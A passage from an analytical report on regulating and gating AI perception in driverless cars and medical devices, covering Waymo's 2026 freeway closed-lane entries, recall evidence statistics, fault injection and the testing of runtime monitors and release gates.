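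The Act also addresses the problem that delayed the Cruise decision. It makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold information relevant to safety, and senior managers can be personally liable. None of this has been tested in practice. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

### The AI Act and the cars it leaves out

Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its "high-risk" system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 79 lets national authorities order the provider to do so within 15 working days at most. Article 82 covers a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

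These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law. The listed uses include safety components that manage road traffic, such as a camera system controlling the lights at a junction.

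Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts a group of products, including cars, from nearly all of the Act. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules about AI, it must take the Act's technical requirements into account, but these don't include the duty of corrective action. A car's pedestrian detector therefore falls under the safeguards in vehicle law. The Act as passed in 2024 covers many medical devices that use AI, but in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them into the same group as cars.

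### Devices that may change within limits

US law for medical devices uses both approaches. Most AI that reads scans needs FDA clearance before sale, and the manufacturer usually gets it by showing that the product is as safe and effective as a device already on the market. After that, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report this within ten working days. Here too, "recall" includes repairs on site, so even a recall in the most serious class may be just a software update.

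Unlike NHTSA, the FDA can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a device and to tell hospitals to stop using it if there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. The FDA offers a hearing after it issues the order, and can then turn the order into a mandatory recall. It seldom does, since manufacturers nearly always act first.

Updates are a problem for advance approval because manufacturers would put off improvements if every retrained network needed a new review. A 2022 law therefore allows a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their effect on benefits and risks. A change that follows the plan needs no further submission.

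Suppose a network marks suspected bleeding on brain scans of adults. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for new makes of scanner if each new version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a locked test set and does no worse than the old version on any existing scanner. A version that fails stays out of use. Using the network on children's scans would need a new review, because that changes what the device is for.

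This is a release gate with the threshold fixed before the results are known, which California's permit rules don't require. The plan should also limit the number of attempts at the locked test set. Hospitals still need to monitor the device in use.

### Certify and recall, or approve first

The best argument for self-certification is that the decisive evidence doesn't exist before release. California requires 100,000 miles of testing before a light driverless car can enter commercial service. Even a car with ten times the average US rate of fatal events would have roughly a 99% chance of finishing those miles without one. An approval based on those miles would delay release and give false reassurance.

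People can also die when an update that fixes a safety problem is delayed. Zoox released its new smoke software eight days after deciding on a recall, and a month's review before release would have delayed it. Nolte and colleagues add that an approval system needs suitable rules before the technology can enter the market, and regulators with enough expertise to write those rules.

But many perception failures are easy to find in advance, so it is hard to justify discovering them through crashes. Darkness, fog and low sun are known hazards, and a few hundred test encounters in each would expose a detector that barely works there.

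Approval in advance also puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the data. Under a recall system, the regulator has to extract the evidence first, and by then withdrawal has become expensive. Refusing to allow FSD in fog before launch would have inconvenienced no existing users, whereas millions of cars now have it. Requiring approval also doesn't have to drive companies away. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the industry's trade association welcomed California's 2026 rules as a "clear, workable path". The association had reason to welcome them, since the same rules opened the state to driverless trucks.

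Whether to rely on approval in advance or on the power to restrict cars already on the road depends on the kind of failure. Approval in advance is clearly better for conditions that testers can reproduce, if the company must prove compliance for each condition separately. For rare combinations of events, such as a pedestrian thrown from one car's path into another's, no affordable test programme will show whether the cars respond safely, so the public depends on an authority that can restrict them within hours. Repairs need their own quick approval route, and a change plan like the FDA's would suit cars well.

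Missing information can delay a regulator even when it has the power to act quickly. The DMV could have suspended Cruise on 3 October, but it took three more weeks to do so, and it did not have the full video for the first ten days of that period.

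## Lifting a restriction after a fix: Waymo on freeways in 2026

After a gate stops a system, someone has to decide when it may run again. Waymo faced that decision repeatedly in 2026 because its driverless cars kept entering freeway lanes closed for construction. The company changed its software or operating rules three times, but after each change its cars again drove into closed lanes. In November, California took over the decision for freeways in the state.

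### Twenty-four entries into closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began using California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The first entries in Waymo's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), are from Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In these incidents, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures and how they responded.

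On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver.

In the report it submitted on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy as still to come. In the amended report that NHTSA received on 2 July, the company dated the first software updates to 16 June and the return to freeways to 25 June. All the cars had the new software by 29 June. Engadget puts the return in July. *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, on the French technology site Clubic, describes a gradual return from the end of July. The dates may refer to different stages, such as driving without passengers and then public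 rides.

The entries resumed in the autumn. Waymo reported eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the next day a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers zigzag slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back while someone clears the road ahead.

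Also on 6 November, Waymo narrowed where its cars could drive in order to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three of its cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, this time including those with its newer sixth-generation system. Rivers reports that, as of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and had not resumed freeway service.

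A journalist from The Verge suggested in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the fleet already had a fix. Waymo's statement in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* contradicts this. The update Waymo has finished is for a separate recall over police officers directing traffic by hand.

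### Failed recognition or a bad choice of manoeuvre

Waymo explained the Phoenix and Bay Area entries differently. It wrote that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs, which is a perception failure. It said the Bay Area cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone, for example by not realising that the cones form a barrier, is also a perception failure. But a car that recognises a closed lane and enters it to avoid a stopped lorry has made a bad choice of manoeuvre. Because of the "and/or", Waymo's explanation doesn't establish which of these happened, or whether it was the same for all seven cars.

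For the autumn entries, Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both recognition and avoidance. He credits the phrase to the DMV, but his link leads to Waymo's recall filing. In the flood recall, by contrast, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars might slow but not stop after detecting the water.

The June software addressed both possible causes. It improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned construction and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Fixing every suspected cause at once is sensible when people are working in these zones, but nobody can tell afterwards which change worked. A month with few or no incidents might be due to the better construction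 information, with the cars no better at recognising a closure it doesn't include.

The remedy also had gaps that a reviewer could have found by reading its description. One part improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected a possible construction zone. Accounts of the traffic break on Interstate 280 mention patrol cars but no construction, so this part probably didn't apply there. Remote help is also slow for a freeway. In 2023, Cruise's remote staff connected to their car within five seconds, but a car at 70 mph covers more than 150 metres in that time.

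Philip Koopman, an outside safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon who analysed the Cruise crash, suspects that the deeper cause is Waymo's move to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. According to Clubic, he told The Verge that Waymo has struggled with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since that move. If he is right, it may be hard to separate recognition from the choice of manoeuvre, because the same training shapes both.

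### No collisions, but an imminent hazard

Waymo emphasises that the autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports the same of the 13 spring entries. According to Potter, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

The DMV found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people and machinery were working. It added that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May entries, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

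Waymo's facts don't refute the DMV's finding. If each entry independently has the same chance *c* of ending in a collision, the chance of 24 entries without one is (1 − *c*)²⁴. This stays above 5% until *c* reaches about 12%, so the record is compatible with a collision in almost one entry in eight. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because several cars entered on the same day and probably met the same conditions.

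The overall crash record is no better as a defence because it comes mostly from situations other than the one in question, as did the record Cruise cited after its car dragged a pedestrian. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, so "isolated" is a poor description. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a gap in the cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas if one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly. The DMV had the better argument, particularly since earlier fixes had not ended the entries.

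### What each restriction required

The Los Angeles Times counts two freeway pauses, in May and November, but Waymo's recall report also describes the April restriction. The conditions for lifting each of the three were different.

| Restriction | Condition for lifting it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April, by Waymo | New operational measures are in place | Seven entries on 18 May |
| May, by Waymo | The root causes are identified and addressed | Eleven entries from 1 October to 9 November |
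| November, by the DMV | Waymo demonstrates that its corrective actions are effective | Freeway service still off on 30 November |

Waymo could meet the April condition by finishing a piece of work, even if it didn't solve the problem. The May condition was better because it required an explanation. But the amended report announcing the return to freeways still contains the "and/or", and its field for the cause is blank. Waymo may have known more internally, but on the public record, the cars returned before anyone had established why they entered the lanes.

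The DMV's condition is the only one about results. CBS News reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and that the department will review that evidence. The reported conditions don't specify a number of miles or closures, or a maximum failure rate. This gives the department room to judge evidence it hasn't seen yet, but Waymo doesn't know how much evidence is enough. If the department lifts the order, the public will find it hard to tell whether it had good reasons.

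### What a quiet period can prove

Suppose Waymo returned to freeways with new software and had no entries for a while. The eleven autumn entries happened in 40 days, or 0.275 a day. If the rate were still λ per day and the entries were independent, the chance of none in *t* days would be:

e^(−λ*t*)

Setting this to 5% gives *t* = 3.0/λ. With λ = 0.275, about 11 days without an entry would be enough to reject the old rate at 95% confidence. To show a tenfold reduction, the company has to reject a rate of 0.0275 a day, which takes about 109 such days.

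Those figures are optimistic. Three entries were at one closure on 5 November, and another three came on 9 November. If each group counts as a single occasion, the eleven entries make at most seven occasions, and the waiting times grow to about 17 and 171 days. The choice of 40 days matters even more, because it covers only the bad period. Counting from the return on 25 June gives eleven entries in 138 days and waiting times of 38 and 376 days.

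The same arithmetic would have been falsely reassuring in the summer of 2026. The 13 spring entries fell within 38 days, so about 88 days without one would have been enough to show a tenfold reduction in the rate. The published accounts mention no entry between 25 June and 1 October, a gap of 98 days. If there were none, Waymo could have claimed that reduction before the end of September, but 11 entries followed in the 40 days after the gap.

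The most likely explanation is that the cars' daily exposure to closures differed between spring and summer. Cars that return gradually meet few closures at first. Engadget reports that Waymo expanded its California service in August, which may have brought more cars to more construction sites. The calculation holds only if the cars meet as many closures as before, of the same kinds and at the same hours. Counting days doesn't establish this, so the evidence should include a count of closures.

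### Why a restricted fleet learns so little

A restriction keeps cars out of the situations that would show whether the fix works. Waymo hasn't published how many closed lanes its cars pass, so these figures assume 275 a day during the autumn. At that volume, the cars would have entered one closed lane for every 1,000 they passed. Rejecting this rate takes 2,995 closures without an entry, and showing a tenfold reduction takes 29,956.

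| How the cars meet closures | Closures per day | To reject the old rate | To show a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeway service | 275 | 11 days | 109 days |
| Service with 5% of the former exposure | about 14 | 218 days | about 6 years |
| Twenty supervised test cars, ten closures each | 200 | 15 days | 150 days |
| No freeway driving | 0 | Never | Never |

Returning to freeways at 5% of the former exposure protects the public well, but it would take years to produce much evidence that the fix works. The evidence would be even weaker if the cars also avoided every closure on their maps, because they would then meet only the few, unusual closures that aren't mapped. A small return is the right way to begin, but the regulator shouldn't accept a clean record from it as proof.

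Supervised driving can collect evidence faster because the company can deliberately send its test cars to closures. Kelety reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. However, 200 passes a night might involve only 20 different sites. If the testers count each site once, rejecting the old rate takes 150 nights instead of 15.

If a safety driver takes over 60 metres before the cones, testers don't know whether the car would have entered the work zone. They should count every such takeover as a failure unless a replay in simulation shows that the car would have stayed out. Because the driver has little time to react at freeway speed, the software should pass a test on a closed track before it approaches real road workers.

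Simulation can replay all 24 known entries with the new software, which isn't ready if it still enters any of those lanes. Software that passes may have learned only those 24 cases, so testers can also vary each scene by moving a cone, removing a sign, adding rain or placing a stopped lorry in the open lane. As with the flood, giving the planner the true position of the closure during a replay can separate planning errors from perception errors. Simulation results are more convincing for planning than for perception, because a simulated cone in simulated light may be easier to recognise than a dirty, real one at night.

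### The school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall shows what can happen when nobody has to prove that a fix works. Waymo told NHTSA in a filing dated 10 December 2025 that its cars could stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus and then move off while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. By then, all the affected vehicles had received new software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether that update had failed. According to The Straits Times, the inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

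That last fact is not conclusive, because most of a fleet's citations can come after a fix that largely worked. If a fleet collects 12 citations in the 51 days before an update that prevents 80% of violations, it would still collect about 16 in the following 11 months. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

Whether the update worked also depends on what it was supposed to achieve. If Waymo had promised that its cars would no longer pass stopped school buses, one confirmed violation would show that the promise was false, whereas the 16 violations in the example would be consistent with a promised 80% reduction. A company should state its target when it announces the fix, because afterwards it can describe almost any improvement as success.

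The two recalls put the burden of proof on different parties. Waymo's cars kept driving past school buses while NHTSA looked for evidence that the remedy had failed. The cars stay off California's freeways, however, until Waymo shows that its remedy works. The second arrangement is safer after a failed fix, and it is practical for freeways because the cars can take other roads. Keeping them away from every school bus would mean closing much of the service on school days.

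The school-bus failure also shows how easily a test can end too early. The cars often recognised the bus and stopped. The other November recall, over hand signals, followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A test that ends when the car stops would miss the fault in both cases. It has to continue until the bus has folded in its stop arm or the officer has waved the car on.

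### A sound rule for resuming

A rule for lifting a restriction should first require an explanation of the failure. The explanation is established when engineers can use it to make the failure appear and disappear. If the suspected cause is that the car ranks a stopped lorry above a closed lane, changing that ranking in a replay should keep the car out of the lane, and restoring it should make the car enter again. Any of the 24 entries that doesn't respond this way has another cause, and the restriction should stay until someone finds it. With an end-to-end network, engineers may not be able to isolate a cause as clearly, and they would then need more test evidence to make up for the weaker explanation.

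The fix also has to work in cases the developers haven't seen. The failures changed form during 2026, from ramp signs in Phoenix to gaps between cones in the Bay Area to patrol cars weaving across Interstate 280. A test set built only from past entries would not have covered any of these new forms as they appeared. The independent testers who keep the test set should include cities and layouts that the developers didn't use for the repair.

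Once the cars pass those tests, they should return in stages, which California's 2026 rules allow. If Clubic's account is right, Waymo's summer return was also gradual, so staging alone didn't prevent the autumn entries. Each stage should end after a fixed number of closures, however many weeks that takes. An expansion like the one in August should count as a new stage.

Finally, the rule needs a threshold for stopping again. Suppose each stage covers 1,000 different closures and the tolerable rate is one entry per 10,000 closures. The table compares a fix that just meets this target with one that left the rate at one per 1,000.

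| Rule for one stage | Chance of stopping a good fix | Chance of stopping a failed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one entry | 10% | 63% |
| Stop after two entries | 0.5% | 26% |

Stopping after a single entry is the better rule here. Over three stages, it would catch a failed fix 95% of the time, but it would also interrupt a good one about a quarter of the time. Unnecessary interruptions would hurt Waymo's business. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Koopman's view that airport trips, which depend on freeways, are a huge part of that business. Some passengers would also switch to human drivers, who may be less safe. But the cars can keep working on surface streets during an interruption, whereas wrongly continuing puts road workers in front of a car at freeway speed.

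A one-entry threshold would have suspended freeway service in the autumn of 2026 after the first of the eleven entries and could have prevented the other ten. The first response in the published accounts is the narrowing of 6 November, which came after eight entries and left the cars on the freeways.

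## Testing whether the gate itself works

Every gate depends on detection, a timely response and an organisation that obeys it. For example, a rule that suspends freeway service after one entry into a closed lane fails if the company misses the entry, the order doesn't reach the cars before they meet the next closure, or someone overrides it. Suppose a gate detects 95% of the cases in which a component is out of specification, responds in time to 95% of those, and staff let 80% of those responses stand. The gate stops about 72% of the cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80), but a company that tested only detection would report 95%.

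### Damaging the input on purpose

Real failures are rare and most go unlabeled, so testers create their own. In fault injection, they corrupt sensor data in a known way, run the component and its gate on the result, and check whether the gate reacts. Because they know when each fault begins, they can count the faults the gate misses and measure how long it takes to react to the rest.

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) released an open-source toolkit with 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The faults include blurred and cracked lenses, lost or repeated frames, misaligned sensors, rain, snow and fog. Where a fault can vary in strength, testers choose among four levels.

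Some faults are hard to notice because the data still looks normal. One fault-injection routine delays the camera's images by up to 0.8 seconds. Each image is sharp and plausible, but at 70 km/h the car travels about 16 metres during the longest delay. Data from a lidar that has shifted on its mounting also looks normal until it is compared with another sensor's data. Testers who inject only blur and noise don't test the checks that would find these faults.

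The lidar fog routine uses a physical formula in which a pulse returning from distance *r* keeps e^(−2σ*r*) of its strength, where σ measures how thick the fog is. The routine discards everything beyond the visibility distance, 3.912/σ. If visibility is 80 metres, the return from a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps only 2% of its strength.

Most of the other severity levels are rules of thumb, and Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated any of them against real damaged sensors. They therefore treat the results as evidence of sensitivity and advise against using them as safety figures. A gate that catches their "severe" blur may still miss the blur from a worn lens. The toolkit applies at most one routine to each frame, but nine of the routines combine faults, such as a cracked lens with condensation. Monitors designed for single faults may miss these combinations.

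Testers can also stage a fault in front of a real sensor. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) used a poster that the lidar registered only as a sparse, unlabelled cluster of points, which conflicted with the camera's output. The researchers later retrain the perception model on recorded scenes, so the next test of the gate needs a new scene.

### What 29 detected faults prove

The formula for a test with no misses works for faults as well as for pedestrians. If *d* is the share of faults that a gate detects, the number of faults needed at 95% confidence is:

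*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*d*)

If a gate catches all 29 faults in a test, the result supports a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 99% at the same confidence takes 299 faults with no misses. A gate with a true detection rate of 95% would pass the 29-fault test only 23% of the time. A less strict test for the 90% rate uses 46 faults and allows one miss.

Faults, like video frames, are often not independent, so 29 slightly different strengths of the same blur on the same drive test little more than one fault. The result also holds only for the kinds of fault sampled, as the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows. The table gives, for each kind of damage, the share of the network's errors that their input monitor rejected.

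| Damage to the image | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 37% | 76% | 96% |
| Blur like frosted glass | 19% | 16% | 70% |

A tester who drew 299 faults from medium and heavy defocus blur would have found that the monitor missed none, and would have claimed a 99% detection rate. The same monitor caught about one error in six under medium frosted blur. Testing only the worst damage would not fix this, because a gate can do well on the worst damage and badly on milder damage that still causes many errors.

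Nobody has a complete list of the ways a neural network can go wrong. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying machine learning deviations* sets the task of finding them, but its practical guidance reads only "To be determined". A published detection rate should therefore come with a list of the faults tested and a separate result for each kind. Supporting a 90% detection rate for each of five kinds takes at least 5 × 29 = 145 faults. Testers should also keep a few kinds secret from the monitor's developers, because results on those are the best available clue to how the monitor will handle unforeseen faults.

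*EvoEye* (2026) also describes a program that searches for a monitor's blind spots by altering simulated traffic scenes and concentrating on those where the monitor's predictions are poor or erratic. This should find weaknesses faster than random sampling, but the cases it finds can't go into the formula above, because the program looked for them where the monitor was weak.

### Submitting bad models to the release gate

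A release gate accepts or rejects whole models, so the equivalent test is to submit models known to be out of specification. For instance, an independent tester could train a detector without any images of children and send it through the normal review with the usual paperwork. The reviewers would not know which submissions were planted. Someone outside the review would keep a list of the planted models and make sure that none reached a car, even if the reviewers approved it.

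A gate's chance of stopping a failing model depends on how far the model exceeds the limit. In the earlier test of 1,000 encounters with a 7% limit, a gate that blocks only on proof of failure would almost certainly stop a model that misses 12% of pedestrians, but it would release one that misses 8% about seven times in ten. A trial that used only very bad models would not reveal this weakness.

Other planted models should perform well on average but have one serious gap, such as missing every road worker, to show whether the gate checks each group separately. A model that breaks a single written limit, as SMIRK's component did, would show whether the reviewers compare results with the original requirement. Some submissions should meet the specification, because otherwise a gate that refused everything would get a perfect score.

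### Hazards prevented and availability lost

The same problem affects runtime monitors. With medium defocus blur, Dario and colleagues' input monitor caught every error because it rejected every image, including the 58% that the network had got right. Testers therefore need many cases that the gate should let through. One test in *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) uses 2,211 clips from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and every clip ends in a collision. The paper acknowledges that such a set can't show how often a system would give drivers false alarms.

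Many studies score a monitor on how well it separates unusual images from familiar ones, which doesn't show whether it prevents harm. The earlier table of landing monitors instead groups images by whether the component was right and whether the monitor accepted its output. Its three columns show what Dario and colleagues call safety gain (wrong and rejected), residual hazard (wrong and accepted) and availability cost (correct but rejected), each as a share of all images.

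In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied these measures to an object detector on real driving images. They counted an error as hazardous only if the detector missed a stopped car in the vehicle's path. The detector missed at least one object in roughly 40% of the samples, but only about 0.5% contained a hazardous miss. They trained four monitors to predict errors from conditions such as weather, time of day and contrast, and compared them with one that decided at random.

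The counts below are calculated from the published rates. Some of those rates seem to be percentages of all 2,626 test samples, and others percentages of the roughly 2,290 samples within the operational design domain (ODD).

| Monitor | Hazardous misses prevented | Samples rejected without a hazardous miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 11 of 13 | 77% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 5 of 13 | 39% |
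| Decision tree | 3 of 13 | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules (the study's own method) | 0 of 13 | 3% |
| Random choice | 4 of 10 | 43% |

Salvi and colleagues' fuzzy monitor prevented none of the hazardous misses, so the table supports their conclusion that it reduces availability only slightly, but not their conclusion that it improves safety. They suggest that the monitor had little room to improve safety because the ODD already excluded the detector's worst conditions. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the monitor helps against this hazard.

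Most of the neural network's apparent advantage disappears after accounting for how much it rejects. It prevented 11 of the 13 hazardous misses by rejecting 77% of the samples, but rejecting that many at random would prevent about 10. None of the four monitors clearly beats random rejection, though 13 hazards are too few to reveal a modest advantage. A fair test would compare each monitor with random rejection at the same rate and include enough hazards to tell them apart.

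### Whether the response comes in time

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and vehicles, notes that detection alone can't prevent harm and that a system must respond while intervention is still possible. It calls for testing the safeguards individually and together, because one fault can disable several.

*EvoEye* describes a monitor that reads the internal messages of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and predicts whether the car will collide within three seconds. In simulated tests with a threshold set for 5% false positives, it warned of all 25 highway collisions and 98 of 99 at an intersection. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before impact on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection.

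How much warning is enough depends on the car. In the earlier fog example, a car at 70 km/h needed 71 metres to stop after the monitor raised the alarm, so the warning has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. The median highway warning is early enough, but with 2.8 seconds' warning the car would still hit the obstacle at about 36 km/h unless it braked harder.

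The published precision implies that the monitor also warned in 42 of the 50 highway runs that ended without a collision. A stricter threshold reduced this to 30, but the monitor then missed four of the 25 collisions. At least half of the first highway warnings before a collision came outside the three-second window, so they count as false alarms under the study's own labels. Some of these warnings may have picked up early signs of danger, and others may have preceded a collision by chance. *EvoEye* criticises a rival monitor for the same problem, because it got credit for three collisions although all its warnings came outside the window. Testers should set the window beforehand and give credit only for warnings within it.

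A correct warning achieves nothing if the car doesn't act on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) studied driving models that interpret camera images and plan the car's path. In simulated hazard scenes, the planned path ran into the obstacle 58% of the time at sites from the training data and 65% at new sites. Each scene had an otherwise identical version without the obstacle, which let the researchers attribute differences in the car's behaviour to the obstacle. Gate testers can copy this design by running the same drive with and without the fault. If the car brakes in both runs, it isn't braking because of the fault.

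*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) shows how to measure the effect on the whole car. The researchers ran the same 54 simulated scenarios three times. With perfect information from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54, so the controller was adequate. With the real perception component, it was safe in only 9. When software corrected the component's output during the drive, the car was safe in those 9 and in 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the perception errors fell outside the range the method had derived from earlier data. Because only nine runs were safe without the correction, the test can't rule out that the correction would make one in four safe drives unsafe.

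Good systems usually have too few collisions to compare. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared perception methods on 465 simulated drives each. The best method had 2 preventable collisions and the worst had 8, so the study also counted missed braking and unnecessary hard braking. The best method averaged about three unnecessary hard stops or slowdowns per drive, which gives testers far more events to compare. A trial of a car with and without its gate could use the same counts.

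### Proof tests and fixed blind spots

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, covers automatic protection systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant. Such a system may sit idle for months, and a fault can disable it without anyone noticing. Operators therefore run regular proof tests to check that it still responds, and repair it if it doesn't.

Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and operators test every *T* hours. The chance that the system has already failed is zero just after a test and rises to about λ*T* just before the next one. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore:

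PFD ≈ λ*T* / 2

If a gate has 0.00001 failures an hour and is tested every 1,000 hours, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.00001 × 1,000 / 2 = 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands. Testing every 100 hours would reduce it to one in 2,000.

The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure. If the tests miss a tenth of them, those failures remain and, over 10,000 hours of operation, add 0.1 × 0.00001 × 10,000 / 2 = 0.005, which nearly doubles the total.

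The standard uses this probability for protection that is needed at most once a year. For more frequent demands, such as weekly fog, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The choice matters here because a probability of 0.005 qualifies for the second of the standard's four safety levels, while 0.00001 failures an hour is just too many for even the lowest.

Proof tests suit parts that work at first and fail later, such as a light sensor, a cable or a brake valve. A monitor that can't recognise low sun has that defect from the first day, and proof testing doesn't remove it. If 5% of the demands on the gate come from low sun, the probability of failure is about 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055. Testing ten times as often reduces only the second term, which brings the total to 0.0505. Repeating a test that the monitor has already passed won't reveal the blind spot, so testers need to try new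 kinds of fault. They should also repeat the detection tests after any change to the software, the camera or the ODD.

### Whether the organisation obeys

A drill shows whether people can act. On a Friday evening, an auditor might send the duty manager an invented report that the detector's miss rate at dusk has passed its limit, then time each step until the last car has stopped driving at dusk. The slowest car matters more than the average, because a car without a phone signal may keep driving under the old limits. A discussion wouldn't reveal this, so the drill should restrict at least a few real cars, with the same precautions as a real stop.

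Drills are weaker evidence that staff are willing to stop the cars, since staff who suspect a drill lose nothing by stopping them. Better evidence has to come from real decisions. An auditor should list every refusal, restriction and override, with the evidence available at the time, the person who signed and what happened next. For waivers, the auditor should check whether anyone enforced the expiry date. The list should also include versions that developers withdrew before the review, because some of these are unrecorded refusals.

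A record without refusals is hard to interpret. If one release in 20 is out of specification, the chance that 40 releases include no bad one is 13%, so a gate that approved all 40 has probably let at least one bad release through. But if the developers produce fewer bad releases than that, the gate may have had nothing to refuse. Planting models known to be out of specification would help to distinguish these cases. Refusals are also hard to judge because a refused version never drives, but running it in simulation gives at least a rough idea of whether refusing it was necessary.

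An auditor can also test the decision-maker's independence by asking who sets that person's pay, who can remove them, and whether they see the raw results or only the project team's summary. A more direct test is to give an outside panel past files with the names removed. If the company approved 18 of 20 versions and the panel approves 11, the auditor should examine the files on which they disagree. The insiders may know something about the system that the panel doesn't, but they should be able to explain it.

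Replaying past incidents tests the whole chain. Testers give the gate only the information available at each moment and record when it would have closed. In the Tempe crash, the car first detected the woman from about 113 metres away. With the same reaction time and braking as in the fog example, it needed about 75 metres to stop, so a monitor for changing labels would have had to act within about 1.8 seconds. A replay of the recording would show whether the labels had changed often enough by then.

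A replay of human decisions needs the same care. For the Cruise crash, the replay must not give the California DMV the full video before the date the department received it.

Designers who know how past incidents ended can adjust a rule until it would have closed the gate before every one. They should therefore set some incidents aside for the final test. They should also run the rule on uneventful periods. If a rule would have closed the gate before nine of ten past incidents, but also 30 times needlessly in an ordinary year, staff would probably have learned to override it.

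## How other industries withdraw equipment and permission to operate

Gates for AI perception are too new to have much of a record, but aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil have withdrawn equipment and permissions under fixed rules for decades. In one well-documented failure in British military aviation, a safety case missed the hazard that later destroyed an aircraft.

### Satellite navigation: a receiver that bounds its own error

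A pilot descending through cloud on satellite guidance can't see how far the displayed position is from the true one. The receiver can't measure this error either, but it can calculate a protection level, an upper bound on the error that holds with very high probability. It compares this with the alert limit, the largest position error allowed for the approach. If the protection level is higher, the pilot is not allowed to use the satellite guidance for that approach.

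In North America, this calculation relies on the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs. The WAAS performance standard, *GPS WAAS PS* (2008), sets limits for each type of operation.

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 2 nautical miles | none | 15 s |
| Approach with sideways guidance only (LNAV) | 556 m | none | 10 s |
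| Approach with vertical guidance (LPV) | 40 m | 50 m | 6.2 s |
| The same, down to 200 feet (LPV-200) | 40 m | 35 m | 6.2 s |

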